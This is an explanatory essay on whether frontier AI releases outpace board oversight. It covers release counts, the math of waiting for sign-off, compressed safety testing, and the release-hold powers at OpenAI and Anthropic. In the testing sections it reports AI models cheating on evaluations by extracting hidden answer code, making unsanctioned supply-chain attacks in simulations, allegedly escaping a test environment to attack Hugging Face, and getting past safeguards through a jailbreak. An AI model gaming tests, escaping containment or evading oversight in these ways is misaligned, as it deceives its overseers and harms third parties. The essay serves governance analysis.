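# Should AI Releases Slow Down to Match the Pace of Board Governance?

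## What are release cadence and governance cadence?

Release cadence is how often a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) makes new models, or significant updates to old ones, available to users. A model is the trained software behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Governance cadence is how often, and how quickly, the people responsible for oversight can examine a matter and decide it. AI companies now release new models every few weeks, while a large company's directors usually meet a handful of times a year. If models become ready faster than directors can examine them, a company can delay their release, get its directors to decide sooner, or release first and have the directors examine them afterwards.

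### Directors, committees and managers

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with other managers. Most directors are part-time outsiders. The *U.S. Spencer Stuart Board Index* (2025), a recruitment firm's yearly survey of the S&P 500 (an index of large listed American companies), found that boards averaged 10.7 directors, 86% of them independent under stock-exchange rules. The average independent director sat on 2.1 listed companies' boards.

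Spencer Stuart describes the board's purpose as overseeing and advising management, guiding long-term strategy, overseeing risk and planning for the next chief executive. That list does not include launching products, which managers ordinarily decide on under policies that the board may have set. A rule that a release cannot go ahead without the directors' approval, or sign-off, therefore takes them somewhat outside their usual role.

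Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors each. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) names the usual minimum: an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for pay, and a nominating and governance committee for the choice of directors. A safety committee, in the sense that matters here, is a committee of directors charged with overseeing safety and security. OpenAI has one. Technology boards have little tradition of the kind: Spencer Stuart found a committee for environment, health and safety at 43% of energy companies and 45% of utilities, but at 1% of information technology companies. (The energy committees deal with quite different hazards, so they are a precedent only for giving directors the job at all.)

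A review group of employees can meet every day if it has to, but its members work for the managers whose launch they are judging.

### A model from training to retirement

A company first trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In pre-deployment testing, staff or outsiders then evaluate the model's safety before it reaches users. An outsider may be an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. A fixed launch date can shorten testing, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meanwhile, employees may be using the model in their own work. This internal deployment can begin long before release.

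Developers often release models in stages. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes one example. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September 2026 it gave access to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, and kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

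Companies can change a model after its launch. OpenAI's model release notes record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, under the same name. On 24 June, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company replaced the model behind the label "chat-latest", so software using that label began to get a different model. Companies can also suspend access to a model. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. A company can also announce a model's retirement within months of launching it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* includes a 23 November notice that OpenAI would retire GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had launched on 9 July.

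This makes releases hard to count. The releases that matter for oversight are major ones, meaning new models or updates that change capability or behaviour enough to call for a fresh safety assessment. A new version number is only a rough sign of a major release, because some renamed models differ little from their predecessors and an update under an old name can be major.

### Counting meetings

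S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in Spencer Stuart's 2025 survey, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. The number of meetings ranged from two to 28, with 32% of boards meeting five times or fewer and 53% meeting six to nine times. Company size seems to matter little, since boards of mid-sized companies averaged 7.0 meetings in a companion Spencer Stuart index (2025). Audit committees met 8.1 times a year, compensation committees 5.6 and nominating committees 4.7.

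In Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?*, vice chairman Joe Griesedieck attributes the fall in board meetings to committees doing a growing share of the work. That may be so, but the audit committees in Spencer Stuart's survey also met less often than a decade earlier (8.1 times, down from 8.8).

These are averages for large companies of every kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies when Spencer Stuart collected the data, so the figures are only a benchmark for ordinary practice. Governance cadence also depends on more than the number of meetings, because directors need to understand what managers present to them. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), based on responses from about 600 directors of listed American companies, found that boards were still developing the skills, information flows and oversight practices they need to govern AI.

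### Counting releases

The count below covers the twelve months from 5 December 2025 to 4 December 2026. A launch is a date on which a company first offered customers a new general-purpose model in its main family (GPT, Claude or Gemini) under a new name or version number. Public previews count. Two models launched on the same day count as one launch, since a single meeting could deal with both. The count excludes image, speech, video and robotics models, other specialised models, invitation-only models and updates released under an existing name.

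| Company | Launches | Models | Average per 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Google | at least 8 | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 4 Carbon, 4 Hydrogen, 4 Neon; 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon together as one | at least 2.0 |
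| OpenAI | at least 7 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | at least 1.7 |

Anthropic's figure comes from a single dated list, the company's *Claude Platform release notes*, and covers the period up to 9 November. It excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available by invitation in April.

The Google and OpenAI figures are minimums because they include only launches that a notice dates to within the year. Google's own developer notes date its launches up to March. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that mirrors those notes, shows Gemini 3.5 Flash in service by 24 June, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* dates three launches within nine days of November. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon came out between late June and late October, and the table counts them as one launch in case they shared a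 date.

OpenAI's year of releases began with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, according to a copy of the ChatGPT notes, Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025). Users of its developer forum were discussing GPT-5.4 mini and nano by 18 March. OpenAI rolled out GPT-6.1 Sol gradually around the start of autumn, beginning with Pro subscribers. Its release notes date GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October.

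A stricter count includes only launches that put a new model at the top of a company's generally available range. Six of Anthropic's twelve launches qualify (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, then Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), which is still an average of one every two months. The rest were mostly cheaper or faster models. Launches also became more frequent during the year, with five of the twelve between 1 September and 9 November.

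### How long would a model wait?

Suppose that a board meets every 91 days, or four times a year, and that every release needs its sign-off at a meeting. A model that becomes ready just after a meeting waits the full 91 days, and one that becomes ready on the morning of a meeting does not wait at all. If models become ready at random times, every wait between those limits is equally likely. With T for the gap between meetings,

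average wait = T / 2 = 91 / 2 ≈ 45 days.

At Anthropic's rate of twelve launches a year, an average of three models would be waiting at each board meeting. If the board instead met as often as the S&P 500 average, meetings would be about 51 days apart, models would wait about 26 days on average, and an average of fewer than two would be waiting at each meeting.

The average wait is shortest when meetings are evenly spaced. If the same four meetings came in pairs, with alternating gaps of 30 and 152 days, the average gap would still be 91 days, but the average wait would rise to about 66 days because a model is much more likely to become ready during a long gap than a short one. (The general formula for the average wait is the average of T² divided by twice the average of T, where T is the gap between meetings.) Putting off a decision until the next meeting adds further delay. A hold is a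 decision to delay or cancel a release until the company has met stated concerns. If only the full board can lift a hold, a concern that engineers fix in a week may still delay the release by a quarter of a year.

Real launch dates cluster more than random ones. If Anthropic's twelve launch dates were the dates its models were ready, and a board met on the last day of each calendar quarter, the average wait would have been 39 days. The board would have considered two models in March, four in June, four in September and two in December. The June agenda would have included both Claude Opus 4.7, ready since 16 April, and its replacement, Opus 4.8, ready since 28 May, so the directors would have been asked to approve a model that was already out of date. If the board had instead met on 31 August and 30 November, 91 days apart, five models would have been waiting at the November meeting.

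These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Managers who knew the meeting dates would aim for them, which would shorten the waits but also put pressure on testing just before each meeting. Boards can also call special meetings, some of which are already included in Spencer Stuart's averages. In this calculation, the delay comes almost entirely from the meeting schedule and does not depend on how long directors need to review a model.

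### Three answers

The company can slow its releases so that no major release goes out before the directors have met and approved it. On the quarterly schedule, this delays each model by about 45 days, during which customers go without it and rivals may launch their own.

A company can speed up governance instead of slowing releases. A safety committee that met monthly would cut the average wait to about 15 days, and one that met weekly would cut it to between three and four days. The full board could also set the conditions for a release in advance and leave a few directors to confirm that a given model meets them. At some point, though, more meetings would no longer help, because directors still need time to read and question the evidence.

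The company can instead rely on review after deployment, oversight that begins once a model is in use and can lead to its restriction or withdrawal. Managers approve the launch, and the directors examine it at their next meeting. The 45 days that would have delayed the launch become a period in which people use a model that no director has examined. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime and how much of it the company could undo.

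Most workable schemes would mix these approaches. A company might require a committee's sign-off within days for any model that crosses a danger threshold in its safety framework, let managers approve minor updates, and give the full board a quarterly report on both. Staged release is compatible with any of the three, since starting with a small group of users limits harm during the review.

Slowing releases can mean releasing each model later or releasing fewer models. A fixed wait for sign-off only delays them. A company that finishes twelve models a year and holds each for 45 days still releases twelve a year. To release fewer, it would have to skip some models or merge them.

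Slowing releases is also different from slowing training. While a company holds a finished model for a board meeting, it can continue training the successor and use the finished model internally, perhaps to help build that successor. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers and from faults that would show up in wide use. It does much less about dangers inside the company, such as theft of the model or harmful actions by a model that employees already use. Addressing those dangers would require oversight of training and internal deployment, on dates that don't appear on a release calendar.

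## Has safety testing been cut short to meet launch dates?

In an orderly process, a model is ready for sign-off when testers have finished with it. A company can instead set the launch date first and give testers whatever time is left. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2024, and a member of its safety staff confirmed that the timing was tight. It is less certain whether this has become normal practice, because the reports rely on anonymous sources and the public figures are incomplete. It is harder still to show that shorter testing was worse testing, or that it harmed anyone.

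### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before. They are meant to detect catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party for the product at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three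 complained that the company had planned the celebration before anyone knew "if it was safe to launch". The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete them. Expecting the tight schedule, he and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and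 advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, held back some multimedia features to continue safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The single week also covered only the formal check for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had been looking for other problems for much longer. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes GPT-4o's system card (the safety report published with a model). Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to successive versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch. OpenAI (2024) said that there were more than 70 of them and that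 it had used the weaknesses they found in early versions to build tests for later ones.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour. With an older version in reserve, an alarming result would have meant launching a weaker product instead of cancelling the launch, so there was less pressure to explain such a result away. But the plan didn't give the reviewers more time. When the launch date is fixed, every extra day of testing leaves one day less for judging the results, and the advisory group knew in advance that it would be short of time. In the procedure that OpenAI described on 21 May, eight days after the launch, that group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI also said in that statement that it needed to add time for safety testing before major launches.

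Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described safety work done to meet a shipping date as "rushed and not very solid". He had left in February, so his remark is better evidence about earlier launches than about GPT-4o.

### What the lawsuits add

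Several families and at least one state have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, and their allegations cover the testing period. The most detailed are in Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, a complaint on behalf of the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming. The family argued in the original complaint of August 2025 that the earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

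The dates are consistent with this, since the preparedness team was already discussing a tight schedule with company leaders in April. But a company might pick the day before a rival's event for the publicity, without bringing anything forward. The lawyers cite no document or named witness where they make either claim. They cite "reports" for the one-week figure, then quote the remark about the after-party.

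Later lawsuits make similar allegations. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) described complaints alleging that OpenAI had rushed the release and limited testing. A press release from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, includes the preparedness team's word "squeezed". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by the mother of a 24-year-old who died in July 2025, repeats the after-party remark. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida also alleges an earlier launch date and a one-week evaluation.

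The ten lawsuits seem to rely on one newspaper article for the length of the testing, so they probably don't confirm it independently. The claim about Google is new and needs internal messages or sworn testimony to support it.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The following year, the Financial Times reported a broader claim from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate the newest models, where they had once had months. They compared this with GPT-4, which was tested for six months before its release in March 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarised the report, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers were to have less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about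 to release. A person involved with o3 called this "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

The content of the tests also drew complaints. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* relays the complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. This matters because companies keep training a model until shortly before launch, and late training can change what it refuses to do or how capable it is. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

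OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and could therefore finish sooner. It also said that it tested "near final" models and had taken steps against catastrophic risks.

The detail about the two months is probably the most useful in the report because it gives some idea of what a short test might miss. A one-week test of GPT-4, with the methods of the time, would presumably have missed whatever surfaced in the third month. But GPT-4's testers had never worked with a model that strong and had to discover what to ask it. Once they had found a dangerous capability, testers of the next model could look for it on the first day. The six months may therefore reflect how new GPT-4 was more than how long a test has to be. Six months is also a generous amount of time for testing, and GPT-4 is only one point of comparison.

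Testing earlier versions is easier to defend than it first appears, because it leaves time to fix what the testers find, as OpenAI did with its red-teamers' findings on GPT-4o. A company could reasonably explore an early version for weeks and then repeat the important tests on the final one in a few days. This becomes a problem if the launch date arrives before the company has repeated those tests.

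### How long do outside testers get?

Readers can check these accounts against published testing periods, which don't depend on anonymous sources. The periods below come from miclchen's list of system cards and evaluators' reports, which an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

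| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
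| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. No evaluation in the table lasted that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it could access four weeks (20 business days) before release. It spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the European figure.

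These short periods support the Financial Times' sources on one point, that outsiders get only days or a few weeks for testing. But they do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell to two weeks. If OpenAI did cut testing from six months to days, most of the cut must have come before the first date in the table. AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank between November 2025 and February 2026, but that compares only two models.

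The disclosed periods for outside testing may also be unrepresentative, because many companies disclose none. An outsider who receives a model seven days before launch may work on it for fewer than seven days. The figures exclude the company's own staff, who may have started testing much earlier. A short period for outsiders is still a loss, because outsiders are the only testers who don't work for the managers planning the launch.

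Less is on record about the length of testing from spring 2026 onward. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for "a limited time window" in March. METR (2026) lists the access that OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, but gives no testing period. A British government spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but did not say for how long. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That was a refusal of access rather than a shortage of time, though the result for AISI is similar. In January 2026 a member asked in Parliament which other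 companies had given AISI early access, and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies can also delay a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Twenty business days per launch would not be impossible at the current release cadence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made at least 27 launches between them in the year to December 2026. If one evaluator spent 28 calendar days on each, the average number of models under test at any time would be

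27 × 28 / 365 ≈ 2.1.

An evaluator with two or three teams could manage that on average, though it would need more in a busy autumn. The bigger obstacle is that the companies would have to hand over each model four weeks before launch.

### What can automation speed up?

Automation helps most with tests made up of many separate questions. A company can send a model thousands of prompts at once and have another model grade the answers, so a larger test doesn't have to take longer. It can also keep every trick that got past an earlier model's safeguards and try them all on a new model within hours.

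OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used automated attackers to write prompts that would draw harmful answers out of its models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, so Astra could not score well just by having learned to resist a familiar attacker. In another test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Human testers could not have read that many tasks in the six months spent testing GPT-4, let alone in a week. The length of the testing period therefore understates how much testing a company now does.

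Automated tests can still go wrong, and someone has to catch the errors. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected its published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Other parts of testing, such as developing new tests, need people or time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment. In a later case, AISI published a new evaluation of OpenAI's Astra on 28 September. In simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models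 had. OpenAI's own tests at launch had found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning better at staying within the limits people set for it. Both results may be correct, since they come from different situations. But directors who met on the eve of the launch could have read only OpenAI's results, unless AISI had shared early findings with the company.

Long tasks are hard to compress too. An agent, a model that works through a task step by step, cannot start its fiftieth step before finishing the forty-ninth. AISI also reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. A quick test with a low limit can therefore make a model look weaker than it is. (Some savings are possible here. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough and continues where the uncertainty is high.)

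Safety testing also includes retesting after a fault is fixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed only six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. Testers can find a serious flaw on the first day, but the days after may matter more, because that is when someone independent should check the repair.

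Some faults show up only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI first restricted internal use of Astra before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Trials comparing how well people perform a laboratory task with and without a model's help also take as long as the participants need.

A simple formula shows the limit. If H is the number of days that depend on people or on waiting, C the number of days of computation, and s the factor by which automation speeds up the computation, then

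testing time = H + C / s.

Suppose that a 20-day testing programme contains 8 days of human work and 12 days of computation. Making the computation ten times faster cuts the programme to 8 + 12 / 10 = 9.2 days, and speeding it up further could never bring the total below 8. Hiring more people can shorten the human work, as OpenAI did by booking evaluators in several cities for GPT-4o, but extra staff do not help much when one task has to follow another. A company that cuts testing from months to days because of automation should be able to say which human work it finished sooner and which it dropped. According to others' summaries, OpenAI did not explain this in its reply to the Financial Times.

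### Did less time mean worse testing, or harm?

The clearest evidence of poor testing of GPT-4o concerns the choice of tests. The Raines' lawyers infer from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI originally used single prompts, each with one answer, to test how GPT-4o handled harmful requests. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. In August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

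OpenAI could probably have run a multi-turn test within a week if it had already built one. Three more months of single-prompt testing would have produced further perfect scores. The deadline may still have played a part, though this is a guess, because a team in a hurry tends to run the tests it already has.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. AISI also found cheating in all of its own cybersecurity evaluations,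 so the problem isn't specific to METR or OpenAI. A longer test of the same kind would have had the same problem, and better tests might take months to develop, far longer than any plausible delay to one launch. In a progress report, METR (2026) said that, for the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at launch.

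There is some evidence that sustained testing finds more vulnerabilities. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found over a dozen through repeated rounds of attack during government work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two new ones in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the testers had unusually deep access, including the private reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and versions of the models without the usual refusals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from the extra time.

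The weakest part of the case is the link between worse testing and harm. OpenAI's rushed week of testing in May 2024 was for catastrophic risks, whereas the lawsuits concern the effect of long, intimate conversations on vulnerable people. Another month of the same tests might not have revealed that effect. The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI deliberately changed its instructions on self-harm, once just before the launch and again in February 2025. If they are right, the company was following a policy, and the remedy was to change that policy rather than to test for longer.

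In the Carrier complaint, lawyers for Carrier's mother describe ChatGPT's replies as appropriate throughout 2024 and blame later updates for the change, including one in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew. No test in May 2024 could have examined those updates, so the complaint gives little support to the claim that a longer wait before the first launch would have saved a life. If anything, it supports treating such updates as major releases and testing them separately.

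More testing before release can also do harm if the company does it carelessly. California's Attorney General alleges in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* that experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Testing for longer with weak containment would have prolonged that risk.

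The evidence lacks a comparison group. Nobody has released the same model after both a short test and a long one, and the reports mainly concern one company, whose critics had reasons to speak that satisfied employees elsewhere did not. A company that launched a model after a short test could supply part of the comparison. It could finish the testing its testers had originally wanted, on the version it released, and publish how many of the later findings would have led it to delay.

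## Who can hold a release, and what happened when one was held?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff test a new model and managers decide whether to release it. OpenAI's directors can delay a launch, but it does not need their approval. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models over safety concerns, so a company can hold back even its most advanced product. Press accounts of those decisions mention a chief executive, a head of safety systems and some researchers, but no vote by a board or a safety committee.

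### OpenAI's release decision, step by step

OpenAI's staff first test whether a model has reached one of two danger levels, High or Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and report the results. A separate report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the Safety Advisory Group then reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

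Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the leaders can approve or reject that recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. If a model is rated High, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

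The advisory group is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired it in 2025, when chairs served one-year terms. A spokesperson said the rotation was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

A release can be stopped at several points. The developers may decide that the model is not ready, the advisory group may recommend against release, the leaders may refuse, or the committee may step in. In each case, customers see only that a model they expected has not arrived. The leaders can also reject a recommendation to hold, in which case only the directors could still stop the launch.

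### How the committee gained the power to delay

At first, the committee had less authority and more managers. The board formed it on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after the launch of GPT-4o, to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and its members included Altman and five senior technical employees, among them the heads of preparedness and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and these employees would have been reviewing their own or their colleagues' work.

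OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced changes to the committee's membership and powers. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and have the authority to delay one until the company had addressed safety concerns. It would also receive reports on how models behaved after release.

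The phrase "along with the full board" leaves some doubt about whether the committee can delay a launch by itself or needs the other directors to agree. Later descriptions suggest it can act alone. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe.

Just before O'Brien wrote, OpenAI had reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed both states' consent to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep formal control. OpenAI promised that its decisions about safety and security would put those concerns before financial ones, and the attorneys general made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements.

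Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The California agreement lets him observe all the company's board meetings and see the information its board receives about AI safety decisions. The other three committee members also sit on the OpenAI board. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Even so, a commitment to two attorneys general should be harder to drop quietly than a policy the company announced on its own website.

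Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, though he was speaking in an interview and OpenAI's 2024 statement refers to authority. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper".

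### Why a right to delay is weaker than sign-off

A right to delay and required sign-off differ in what happens when the directors do nothing. A model that needs their sign-off stays unreleased until they approve it, while a model they only have a right to delay goes out unless they object in time.

Suppose the four members of OpenAI's committee decide by majority and split evenly over a launch. The launch would be held if it needed the committee's sign-off, but would go ahead if the committee only had a right to delay it. Under a right to delay, the launch would also go ahead if two members were travelling, or if all four were uneasy but wanted to read more before objecting. Someone would have to make the case for stopping, probably against managers who know the model far better.

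A right to delay also expires when the model launches. If managers brief the committee n days before the launch, and its members need c days to arrange a meeting and r days to read the evidence, they can use the right only if

n ≥ c + r.

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised a briefing but set no minimum time between the briefing and the launch. A briefing the day before would satisfy the wording but hardly the purpose. After the launch, the directors could no longer delay the release and would need the power to restrict or withdraw the model.

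Under the weaker rule, a model that worries nobody doesn't have to wait for a quarterly sign-off, which is a large advantage for a company that releases models every few weeks. Directors can spend their time on the few launches that look dangerous. This works well if managers brief directors honestly and early, and if directors can recognise a dangerous launch from those briefings.

OpenAI's directors do have something close to sign-off at an earlier stage. In September 2024 the company said the committee would approve a combined safety and security framework with clearly defined success criteria for launches. Approving the criteria in advance is efficient because one decision can cover many models. But a director who thinks a model is dangerous even though it meets the criteria has to argue against a standard the committee approved.

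### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

The known changes in 2026 mostly affected staff, tests and safeguards. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In the new document, OpenAI applied its risk process to the covered models it had released and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the concern was that a model might get around human oversight.

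In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring added about 20% to computing needs.

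As far as is publicly known, none of this changed the committee's right to delay a release. But part-time directors depend on staff to find and report problems, so a weaker assessment team would bring the committee fewer reasons to use that right. There is little public evidence on which account in the dispute over the team is closer to the truth.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to go ahead with a potentially dangerous model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic has since changed its commitment on pausing and may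 have changed the approval steps as well.

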